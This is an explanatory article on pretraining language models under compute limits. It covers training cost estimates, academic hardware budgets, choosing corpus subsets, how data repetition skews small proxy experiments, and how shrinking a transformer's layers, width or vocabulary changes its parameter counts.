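# Pretraining with limited compute: data subsets, smaller models, and whether the results hold at full scale

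## Why do researchers train on less data and with smaller models?

Pretraining is the long first stage of training a language model, in which a neural network learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Many questions about this stage are still open, such as which text to train on, in what order, and with what network design. Researchers can rarely answer them by studying a finished model, because they need to compare at least two models that differ only in the choice being tested. Training both at the size of published models costs more than most researchers can afford, so they train smaller models on part of the data and use the results to draw conclusions about the larger model. The smaller model is called a *proxy model* and the larger one the *target model*. A conclusion *transfers* if it also holds for the target.

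### What happens in a pretraining run

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest models that researchers still study have a few million parameters, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similarly structured *layers*. Each token passes through the layers as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's *width*. Researchers can shrink a transformer by removing layers, narrowing them, or both.

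During training the model receives a batch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* measures how far off it was. For a text of n tokens,

L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it),

so the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that really come next. After each batch an algorithm called the optimiser shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. (BERT, a Google model from 2018 that appears several times below, fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Its loss works the same way.)

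*Hyperparameters* are settings chosen before training, such as the batch size, the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). The *random seed* determines the parameters' starting values and often the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed give slightly different results, and the spread among such runs is the *noise floor*. A difference between two designs means little if it is smaller than the noise floor. Most people don't ultimately care about loss, so researchers also test trained models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers.

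### What a run costs

A one-line formula gives the usual estimate of training cost:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

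Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. These figures roughly match Pythia-1B, one of a family of openly documented models that academics often use. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) counted the operations in a single Pythia-1B training step, multiplied by the number of steps, and got 1.9 × 10²¹, so the shortcut is close. Training a model with 160 million parameters on 10 billion tokens takes 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 190 times fewer.

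| | Full run | Reduced run | Full ÷ reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 160 million | 6.25 |
| Tokens processed | 300 billion | 10 billion | 30 |
| Unique tokens, if neither run repeats text | 300 billion | 10 billion | 30 |
| Tokens per parameter | 300 | 62.5 | 4.8 |
| Operations | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 187.5 |

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) uses the compute for BERT-large's original training as a reference budget, calculated as 6 × 303.4 million × 3.3 billion, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. But 3.3 billion is the size of BERT's corpus read once. According to *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget* (Izsak, Berchansky and Levy, 2021), the original training covered 256 million sequences, 128 tokens long for nine tenths of the steps and 512 for the rest. That is about 43 billion tokens,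 so the actual compute was about 13 times the reference budget.

The formula also leaves out work that grows with the length of text the model takes in at once. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a model with 259 million parameters needed 27.9 GPU-hours with inputs of 512 tokens and 83.4 with inputs of 32,000. (GPUs, graphics processors, are the chips that do most of this training; a GPU-hour is one of them running for an hour.)

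### Three reductions in one

The 190-fold saving in the example bundles together three changes, and they do different things to the model.

Using fewer *unique tokens*, which are counted once however many times the model reads them, saves storage and preparation but doesn't by itself save training compute. Training a model on 10 billion tokens thirty times takes as much compute as training it on 300 billion tokens once. The first run makes more *epochs*, or full passes, over less varied text.

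A smaller or shallower model has fewer parameters (N), so it has less capacity to store information from its training data. If it has fewer layers, it also has fewer successive steps to process each token.

A shorter run at the same model size reduces D, the amount of data the model trains on. Stopping a long run early is different, because the learning rate normally shrinks towards zero by the planned end of training, which the stopped run never reaches. Izsak and colleagues tried learning-rate schedules planned for one, three and nine days, stopping every run after 24 hours at most, and the one-day schedule clearly did best.

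The example makes all three changes, which also lowers the token-to-parameter ratio from 300 to 62.5. If the small model behaves differently from Pythia-1B, comparing the two runs can't separate the effects of model size, data variety and training length. Intermediate runs could help separate them. Training the full-size model on 10 billion tokens takes a thirtieth of the original run's compute, and training the small model on all 300 billion takes about a sixth. Training the full-size model on 10 billion tokens repeated thirty times takes as much compute as the original run.

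Researchers commonly combine smaller models with less data. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) cites computational constraints for its choice of two small models, BERT-Tiny (2 layers, width 128) and nanoGPT (12 layers, width 768). Both were trained on a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a much larger web corpus. On a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU released in 2020, nanoGPT took 24 hours. BERT-Tiny took 85 hours despite being far smaller, which shows that parameter count alone doesn't determine training time. Its small batches may have left much of the GPU idle.

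### What a university group can afford

Khandelwal and colleagues' survey is still the usual reference for academic computing budgets; *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) relied on it in November 2026. The survey ran for three weeks in April 2024 and recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in university Slack channels. The 50 researchers who responded, about 60% of them PhD students, came from 35 institutions and were a small, self-selected sample.

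The typical survey respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Most (85%) had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% worked on clusters that could not spread one job over several machines. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Only 17% reported pretraining experiments with models of less than 1 billion parameters.

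Published papers suggest that many language-processing researchers still use only a few GPUs. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected the hardware details reported in 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. Among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 35.9% reported one or two and 11.7% reported nine or more. A100-class chips were still the most common. About half of that year's papers gave no usable count, and the sample includes industry authors, who report larger machines.

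Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how long it would take to pretrain various models on different machines. For each pairing of model and machine, they timed three passes and three parameter updates on random data, then multiplied up to the full number of steps. They also searched up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques for the fastest, keeping the original batch size and number of steps. They estimated that Pythia-1B would take 41 days on four A100 GPUs with default settings and 18 days with the best settings. The 18-day run would use 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 for the original run (64 GPUs for three days). The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia would still need 170 days on the same machine.

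Those 18 days are an extrapolation, and completed runs have been slower. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) retrained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens to study the effect of data order. Their 410-million-parameter model took about 2,730 A100 GPU-hours, or 28 days on four GPUs, compared with the 12 days the benchmark predicts. They may have done less tuning for speed, but a group planning such a run would still be wise to allow twice the predicted time.

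Newer hardware has changed prices more than it has changed the size of a typical machine. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens with RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards, using about nine times the compute of Pythia-1B by the 6ND formula. The run took 17.6 days and cost about $6,900 at $0.31 per GPU-hour. The team derived that rate from the purchase price and electricity of its own machines, since hardly anyone rents these cards out publicly. The total covers one run of the finished recipe and excludes data preparation, failed runs and the small proxy experiments that led to the recipe. The team had 24 cards at first and 96 later; eight cards would need about four months. At the per-card speed the team sustained with 24 cards, four would complete the worked example's 1.8 × 10²¹ operations in about 22 days. Khandelwal and colleagues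 estimated 77 days for four RTX 3090s, the most common consumer card in their survey.

The cost of matching an older model has fallen even further. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer and researcher Andrej Karpathy's figures for matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on an average of 22 benchmarks. Training took about three hours and $73 on one machine with eight H100s, the generation after the A100, compared with a week and about $43,000 for the original.

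A determined group can now pretrain a model of 1 billion parameters, but a study at that size is much harder because each comparison requires more runs. Comparing four data orderings with three seeds each takes twelve runs, and at 18 days per run that occupies a four-GPU machine for seven months. Elgaar and Amiri compared four orderings up to 410 million parameters but had enough compute for only two at 1 billion, and they repeated runs with several seeds only at 14 and 31 million. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* also uses five seeds for its 20-million-parameter model but three for the larger ones. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that without such comparisons, mistaken explanations can go uncorrected. Researchers at first gave the training objective of CLIP, a model that links images to text, too much credit for its success, and it took three years for controlled experiments to show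 this.

Some researchers have worked within a small fixed budget to get the best model for the money. In 2021, Izsak and colleagues limited themselves to 24 hours on one server with eight older GPUs, at $50 to $100 per run. Their model averaged 81.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against 81.5 for the original BERT-base. In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) cut the budget to a single GPU for one day. At the GPU's theoretical peak, that allows 5 × 10¹⁸ to 13 × 10¹⁸ operations, depending on the GPU model, compared with 680 × 10¹⁸ for BERT. Their models still often came close to BERT's scores. Geiping and Goldstein expressly left open whether their findings would hold at larger scale, a question that a proxy study has to address.

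### Large laboratories do it too

Companies with large computing budgets also use much of them on runs they never make public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three developers' research and development compute went into the final training of released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The latter two are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings.

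These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. The OpenAI figure is based on an earlier estimate by the research group Epoch AI, *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, which used press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over. Epoch AI also assumed that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years, which adds $1 billion to the $5 billion total. Even so, final runs would have to cost several times the estimate to make up half of the spending.

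Besides proxy runs, the remaining 80 or 90% includes the generation of synthetic training data, basic research and large models that the companies never released. No public source reports how much of it goes to small-scale tests. These percentages are also shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual arithmetic, because they use chips less efficiently than a carefully prepared final run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, an older study by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, includes experiments in its cost breakdown for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It found that hardware made up 47–67% of development cost, but it does not separate out the hardware cost of experiments. None of these estimates covers spending later than 2025, and budgets have grown a great deal since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for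 2026, roughly triple the year before.

Companies and doctoral students both experiment at small scale because it lets them test more ideas with the same compute. If training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 at 34 million.

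### A number or a choice

Researchers sometimes use small runs to predict a number for the target model, such as the loss it will reach after a given amount of training, so they can decide whether the large run is worth its price. They make these predictions with *scaling laws*, which are formulas fitted to several small runs. More often, researchers only need to choose between options, such as two *data recipes* (particular selections and mixtures of training text), so a small experiment only has to identify which one would perform better at full size. *Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs for which it does this correctly.

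A researcher can pick the right recipe even when the forecasts are badly wrong. If the proxy overestimates both recipes' full-size losses by the same amount, the ranking is still correct. Accurate forecasts can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose small runs forecast a loss of 2.50 for recipe A and 2.52 for recipe B, and the large models come out at 2.53 and 2.51. Both forecasts are within about 1% of the true loss, but they lead the researcher to pick A when B is better.

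## How should a subset of a large corpus be chosen?

A researcher with enough compute to train on 10 billion tokens of a 1-trillion-token corpus has to choose which 10 billion to use. Some selection methods keep roughly the same mixture of text as the full corpus. Others change the mixture, which may make the subset better to train on, but researchers can learn less from it about the full corpus. Any of these methods can also change how many times the same text is repeated during training, and that alone can lead researchers to pick the wrong data from a small experiment.

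### Four ways to cut a corpus

The simplest method is to draw documents at random. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) sets aside the evaluation documents, shuffles the rest with a fixed seed, and takes documents from the top of the list until they fill the token budget. Every document has the same chance of selection, whatever its length, so on average the subset keeps the corpus's proportions of topics and sources. A single draw can still miss a small source with long documents. If books make up 1% of a corpus's tokens and average 100,000 tokens each, a 10-million-token sample contains about one book on average.

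Studies that compare several subset sizes often use nested subsets. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) shuffled its training set once and took the first 128 sequences, then the first 256, and so on up to 131,072. Each larger subset contains all the smaller ones, so a change in loss between two sizes comes from the added text rather than from a new random sample. But an unlucky shuffle affects every size, so it's worth repeating at least one size with another seed.

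Large corpora are usually split into many files, called *shards*, and downloading a few whole shards is much easier than sampling from all of them. If the publisher shuffled the corpus before writing the files, a shard is as good as a random sample. If the files are ordered by source or crawl date, a few of them might contain only one month of web pages or a single programming language. Published comparisons of shard samples with document samples are hard to find, but comparing the sources and document lengths in a few shards is a quick way to check for this kind of ordering.

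A researcher can also set the share of each source directly. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) describes the common schemes. Proportional sampling gives each source its share of the corpus's tokens, which keeps the original mixture and prevents small sources from being over- or underrepresented by chance. Two other schemes change the mixture. Uniform sampling gives every source the same share, and UniMax comes as close to that as it can without exceeding a set number of passes over any source.

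Curated selection uses human judgment, rules or a model to keep only the text considered worth having, so the subset deliberately differs from the corpus.

### MiniPile, a curated subset

The Pile is an 825GB collection of 22 sources, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and the Pythia models learned from it. Kaddour (2023), in *The MiniPile Challenge for Data-Efficient Language Models*, reduced a deduplicated copy to 6GB in four steps:

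1. An existing model, E5-Large, turned each document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
2. The k-means algorithm, which assigns each item to the nearest of a set number of centres, sorted the embeddings into 220 clusters, ten for each of the Pile's sources. Many clusters matched a recognisable topic, such as pure mathematics or property listings.
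3. Kaddour looked at the five documents closest to each cluster's centre and the five farthest from it, and discarded 38 clusters. These held near-duplicates, pornography, website navigation bars, product specifications and long lists of names.
4. The remaining 182 clusters supplied 1 million training documents. In early trials, taking the documents closest to each centre gave worse results than choosing at random within clusters.

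A BERT-base model that Kaddour trained on MiniPile scored 1.9% lower on GLUE than the original BERT. The gap was much wider on CoLA, a GLUE task that tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, where the MiniPile model scored 45.0 and the original scored 56.5. Kaddour's T5 model, which reads one text and writes another, scored 38.5 on a collection of instruction-following tasks, compared with 41.0 for the original T5. The two training runs took 54 and 21 hours on one consumer graphics card.

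These results don't compare MiniPile with the Pile, because neither original model was trained on the Pile. BERT was trained on a different 16GB corpus, only 2.6 times the size of MiniPile, and T5 was trained on 745 times as much data as MiniPile contains. Kaddour also didn't train on a random 6GB of the Pile, so it is unclear how much the curation helped. Kaddour acknowledges that Geiping and Goldstein and one other project did slightly better with random subsets of C4, a web corpus.

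MiniPile is still useful for research on data efficiency, which asks how much a training method can get out of a limited amount of text and needs a small, varied corpus that everyone can share. Whether the corpus resembles the Pile matters mainly to someone who wants to learn about Pile-trained models. If a MiniPile model can't recall obscure names, the cause may be that Kaddour removed the lists containing them. Kaddour removed these lists because they hold long-tail knowledge, meaning facts that appear in very few documents, which even very large models struggle to learn.

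### How a shorter run changes repetition

Even a subset with the right mixture can mislead, because the number of passes over a source depends on the length of the run:

passes = (source's share of the run × tokens in the run) ÷ unique tokens in the source

Suppose a 10-billion-token source makes up 5% of a 1-trillion-token target run. A researcher trains a proxy model on only 10 billion tokens in total and keeps the source at 5% of the mix.

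| | Target run | Proxy, whole source | Proxy, source cut to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the run | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Tokens read from the source | 50 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Unique tokens in the source | 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Passes over the source | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |

In the target run, raising the source's share means a sixth or seventh pass over the same text. In the middle column the source never runs out, so raising its share looks harmless. Shrinking every source by the same factor as the run, here 100, restores the five passes.

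Differences like this are common in real training runs. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026), the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, covered its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and its web crawl less than once. Changing the mixture can also change how often text is repeated. *Olmix* (2026) gives the example of drawing a mixture with 40% code from data that is only 5% code, which oversamples the code by a factor of eight, and recommends capping repetition. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) notes that Pythia's deduplicated versions trained for 300 billion tokens on a corpus of 207 billion, or about 1.45 passes. Training for a single pass over a small sample of that corpus therefore changes the amount of repetition too.

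Held and colleagues used the remedy to test whether methods for mixing data still work when data is scarce. Their corpus, Dolma, had 2.1 trillion tokens, and they assumed a target run of 1.6 trillion. They trained models with 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 14 to 110 billion tokens, once with the full sources and once with each source reduced to a fraction of its size, equal to the length of the actual run divided by that of the target run. For the longest runs, this left about 7% of every source.

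Cutting the sources reversed some of the rankings. Among 15 methods (rank 1 is best), uniform sampling's average rank at the largest scale worsened from 6.5 with full sources to 10.5 with cut ones, while proportional sampling's improved from 10.4 to 5.6. Dolma's Wikipedia portion, which has 3.7 billion tokens, illustrates why. With uniform sampling, a 110-billion-token run goes through it about 1.6 times, but a 1.6-trillion-token run goes through it more than 20 times. The experiment shows that repetition affects the ranking, but Held and colleagues never trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, so they can't confirm that the new ranking is correct.

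MiniMax used a similar procedure at about the same time. According to its technical report, *MiniMax-01* (2025), it removed duplicates from the whole corpus and then downsampled the documents so that each would repeat as often in a small experiment as in the final run. MiniMax reports that the results agreed better with those of much larger runs, but it gives no figures.

### Does matching the repetition work?

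Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, did carry out the target runs. They mixed a small high-quality source with FineWeb, which was large enough that none of it was repeated, and looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on held-out text from the small source. That source was either WikiText, 117 million tokens of highly rated Wikipedia articles, or 120 million tokens of abstracts from PubMed, a biomedical database. The target runs used about 3.7 billion tokens, and the shortest proxy runs used a sixteenth of that. At each of five model sizes, from 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters, the proxy and target had the same number of parameters, so these experiments tested only shorter training.

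In the target run, the largest model did best with 15% WikiText, which meant about five passes over that dataset. The uncorrected proxy did best on WikiText alone, an error of 85 percentage points, because its whole budget covered the dataset only twice. After Zhou and colleagues cut WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, the proxy did best with 5% WikiText, an error of 10 points. With PubMed, the correction reduced the error from 70 points to 15.

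The usual alternative is to run proxies of several lengths and extend the trend to the target. For each mixture tried, running one length and correcting the result uses 6% of the target run's tokens, while running two, three or four lengths without the correction uses 19%, 44% or 94%. Two uncorrected lengths were about as accurate as the correction, bringing the largest model's error down to 9 points on WikiText and 13 on PubMed. The correction therefore needs about a third of the tokens for similar accuracy, although Zhou and colleagues compare its 6% with the whole range from 19% to 94%. With three or four lengths, the uncorrected trend was clearly more accurate than the corrected one on WikiText.

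At 30 million parameters, the correction raised the WikiText error from 25 points to 55. This model did best in the target run when it read WikiText about 24 times. A sixteenth of WikiText is only 7 million tokens, and Zhou and colleagues think that was too little for such a small model to learn from. For mixtures of three sources, one corrected length was no longer enough, but two were enough to find the best mixture for a model with 757 million parameters.

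The target runs were short for the size of their models. The largest model was trained on about 3 tokens per parameter, while the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, is usually put at about 20. It is not yet known whether one corrected proxy is as accurate for longer runs.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. Other early studies found that repetition clearly harmed models, especially larger ones. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained 175 models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text, for 1 to 16 passes, and showed that the two findings are compatible.

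They measured the value of a repeated token as

value = (E − U) ÷ (D − U)

where U is the number of unique tokens, D the total number the model reads, and E the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in a single pass. Suppose a model reads 1 billion tokens four times and ends up as good as if it had read 3.1 billion fresh ones. Its 3 billion repeated tokens did the work of 2.1 billion, so each was worth 0.7 of a fresh token.

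A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as an equal amount of fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. A group that imitates Pythia-1B by training on 10 billion tokens thirty times would therefore get much less benefit than from 300 billion fresh tokens.

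Chai and Xiong also compared each repeated run with a run of the same length on fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was approximately

extra loss ≈ 0.02 · z^1.07, with z = (passes − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens

For a model with 1 billion parameters that reads 5 billion unique tokens four times, z is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.012. For a model with 160 million parameters and the same data, the extra loss is about a seventh of that. A small proxy can therefore train on a subset many times with little harm, and its results give little indication of how much the same subset would harm the target model.

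How the effect changes with model size depends on what else the researcher holds constant. Further runs on web text, some with models of up to 2 billion parameters, gave three different trends:

| Held constant as the model grows | Effect of a larger model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Fewer passes are best | From 15 passes at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion |
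| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Little change | Between 3.7 and 4.4 passes from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Total tokens per parameter (20), half of them from a subset read eight times | Repetition costs less | About a third less extra loss at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million |

The formula may also explain a bias in Zhou and colleagues' correction. They cut the number of unique tokens to a sixteenth but kept the model the same size, which made z sixteen times larger for the same number of passes. Repetition should then hurt the proxy more than the target, and the corrected proxies did use too little of the repeated source at all five sizes. Shrinking the model along with the data would keep z about the same.

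In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how many passes over a specialised source work best when it is mixed with web text that never repeats. They held the token-to-parameter ratio constant, at more than 100. The best number of passes was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. It rose slightly with model size and hardly depended on how much unique text the source had. A number of passes that is safe for a small proxy should therefore also be safe, and perhaps slightly low, for a larger model with the same ratio. The two models also need matching learning-rate schedules, because models tolerated fewer passes when the learning rate began to fall earlier.

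No single limit on repetition fits every source. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, which covers more than 2,000 runs, finds that a scarce source within a mixture is useful for up to 15 to 20 passes. Studies conflict on which text can be repeated most. Li and colleagues found that code could be repeated more than Wikipedia, and that sources with lower loss generally could be repeated more. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repetition did more harm with code than with web text or books, and predictable text in general did worse. Chai and Xiong trained on one source at a time and without weight decay, which is known to reduce the harm from repetition. Either difference could have affected their results. A researcher would do better to test the source in question than to use a limit found elsewhere.

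The order of repetition also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong found that reading each shard several times in a row, instead of making full passes through the data, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, about forty times the increase from the four passes in the example above.

### Sparse models wear out data sooner

Many recent large models are *mixtures of experts*. Each layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model has many more parameters in total than it uses for any one token. Jha and colleagues compared these models with *dense* ones, which use all their parameters for every token. The models used 80 million to 1 billion parameters per token and had up to 8.5 billion in total.

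At 80 million active parameters, dense models could be trained on the same data eight times with little harm, while mixtures of experts began to get worse at four passes. The mixtures performed better than dense models on fresh data but worse after 32 passes. The damage seemed to depend on total parameters: the damage to a dense model with 200 million parameters fell between that of two mixtures with 158 million and 244 million in total, though each mixture used only 80 million at a time. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, let the mixtures beat dense models even at 64 passes, but no remedy made repeated data as good as fresh data.

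*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports a similar limit at a larger scale, where 7-billion-parameter models consistently got worse after more than two passes. A dense proxy is therefore likely to overstate how much repetition a mixture-of-experts target can take. This may not apply to other kinds of sparsity. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studied networks in which many individual connections are missing, and which ones are missing changes during training. According to Li and colleagues, it found that sparse models benefit from more passes than dense models do.

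### When different documents teach the same thing

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that once a model is capable enough, documents with the same meaning act as repeats even if their wording differs. They examined each document's *gradient*, the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. If two documents have nearly the same gradient, the model learns little from the second that it did not learn from the first.

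Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 English web texts and made altered copies, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, because they mostly reflected surface features such as the language. The gradients of a text and its translation were increasingly similar in more capable models.

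They use a simplified model to show what this does to a corpus. Suppose training draws n documents from a pool with K distinct meanings. The number of independent documents they are worth is roughly

n ÷ (1 + ρ · n ÷ K)

where ρ runs from 0, for a model that treats documents with the same meaning as unrelated, to 1, for one that treats them as identical. Ten million documents with a million meanings are worth 5 million to a model with ρ = 0.1, but only 1 million to a model with ρ = 0.9. The same text is a smaller dataset for the better model.

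Larger corpora also contain more documents with similar content. Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million documents from an educational web corpus and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of 10,000 to 100 million. The similarity rose predictably as samples grew to about a million documents, and much faster above ten million. In a corpus of synthetic text, the faster rise began with about a tenth as many documents.

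Even random sampling keeps the proportions of a corpus but loses most of its redundancy. If a corpus contains two versions of a news story, a 1% sample that includes one of them has only a 1% chance of including the other. A small proxy model would also be less sensitive to redundancy than a large target model. Both effects make the full corpus look more useful than it will be for the target model.

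The evidence from actual training is less direct. Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. These models were too small to recognise documents with the same meaning, so the researchers used exact copies instead, which they describe as a worst case. Small pools hardly affected the smallest models but did more harm as model size increased, and a trend fitted to the small models underestimated the larger models' loss. This is partly because training tokens grew in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger drew about ten times as many documents from the same pool. The experiment shows why it is dangerous to extrapolate from small models trained on a small fixed pool, but it doesn't measure how much harm translations and paraphrases do in practice.

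### What a subset leaves out

Cutting a corpus affects rare content most. If a fact appears in 100 documents, a random 1% sample contains one of them on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. For a fact in ten documents, the chance of missing it is 90%. Sampling by source can guarantee that a small source appears, but not that the sample includes a rare fact from that source.

Reading the subset more often doesn't fix this. A hundred passes over the one remaining document show the model the fact as often as the full corpus would, but always in the same words. If that document is missing too, no amount of training on the subset will help. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models learned little from a knowledge-rich source until its share of the mixture passed a threshold. A subset that lowers such a source's share could therefore make the source look useless even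 though the target would learn from it.

The effect of exhausting a source is also hard to reproduce in a proxy run. In the example with five passes, the proxy repeats its 0.1 billion tokens as often as the target repeats its 10 billion, but it never trains on the other 99% of the source and can't show what the target would have learned from it. A run with a few passes also can't show the effect of many. In Jha and colleagues' dense models, loss rose only slightly at eight passes and sharply after 64, so an experiment that stopped at four would have given almost no sign of the later increase.

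## How is a published architecture made smaller?

Deleting half the layers of a published architecture takes one line of code, but it changes the ratio of the model's depth to its width, and the learning rate that suited the original may not suit the smaller version.

### Where the parameters are

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. *Attention* lets a token collect information from earlier tokens. It uses several *heads* in parallel, each with its own slice of the width. The *feed-forward network* then processes each token separately, expanding the token's list of numbers, usually to four times the width, and shrinking it again. Outside the layers, an embedding matrix holds one list of numbers for each token in the *vocabulary*, the fixed set of tokens the model uses.

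For L layers, width d and a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of parameters is roughly

N ≈ 12Ld² + Vd

In a layer of width d, attention has four d × d matrices and the feed-forward network has two d × 4d matrices, for a total of 4d² + 8d² = 12d² parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of width 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257. Its layers hold 12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 85 million parameters, and its token embeddings hold 50,257 × 768 ≈ 39 million, or 31% of the total. The table shows how halving different quantities changes these figures.

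| GPT-2 small with | Millions of parameters in layers | Millions in token embeddings | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 85 | 39 | 31% |
| 6 layers | 42 | 39 | 48% |
| Width 384 | 21 | 19 | 48% |
| 6 layers and width 384 | 11 | 19 | 65% |
| Feed-forward size 1,536 instead of 3,072 | 57 | 39 | 41% |
| Vocabulary of 25,000 | 85 | 19 | 18% |
| 6 heads instead of 12 (same width) | 85 | 39 | 31% |
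| Context of 512 tokens instead of 1,024 | 85 | 39 | 31% |

The embedding share equals V ÷ (12Ld + V), where V is the vocabulary size, L is the number of layers and d is the width. Halving either the number of layers or the width therefore raises the share by the same amount, although halving the width removes about twice as many parameters. Many models use separate embedding matrices for input and output tokens, which would give the full 12-layer design about 162 million parameters, 48% of them in embeddings. Only the output matrix requires much arithmetic, because the model looks up its input embeddings.

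In very small models, the layers hold only a small share of the parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) lists a family of models whose shapes show that a single vocabulary matrix takes up about 94% of the parameters in the 5-million-parameter model, 42% at 57 million and 8% at 902 million.

The 57-million model has 11 times as many parameters as the 5-million model in total, but 100 times as many in its layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore leaves embeddings out of its measure of model size. Loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers when embeddings were counted, but once they were excluded, models of different depths followed a single trend, apart from those with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions.

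A smaller vocabulary can restore the embedding table's original share of the parameters. With six layers and 25,000 tokens, GPT-2 small returns to 31%. But a smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so researchers have to convert loss per token to loss per byte before comparing it with the original's. Vocabulary size also matters in models much larger than GPT-2 small. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a vocabulary of 150,000 can take more than 30% of the memory of a 1-billion-parameter model. They chose 65,029 for their own 1.9-billion-parameter model.

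Shortening the context saves compute but removes almost no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a context of n tokens increases the work in the layers of a model of width d by a fraction of about n ÷ 12d. At 1,024 tokens, the increase is 11% for GPT-2 small and 67% for a model of width 128, so a shorter context saves a larger share of compute in narrow proxies. It also changes what the model learns. Kaplan and colleagues found that modest-sized models trained with a context of only 8 tokens could beat their largest 1,024-token models at predicting the first few tokens of a text, because the 8-token models used all their capacity for those tokens.

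### Deep or wide?

The same number of parameters can form a few wide layers or many narrow ones. Kaplan and colleagues compared such shapes while holding the number of parameters in the layers fixed, and found that the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, both with about 1.5 billion parameters. By the scaling law in the same paper, though, a model needs almost 50% more parameters to lower its loss by 3%. Kaplan and colleagues also set the learning rate for most runs with a rule of thumb based on parameter count alone, which gives both shapes the same rate, and noted that the best rate might depend on width too.

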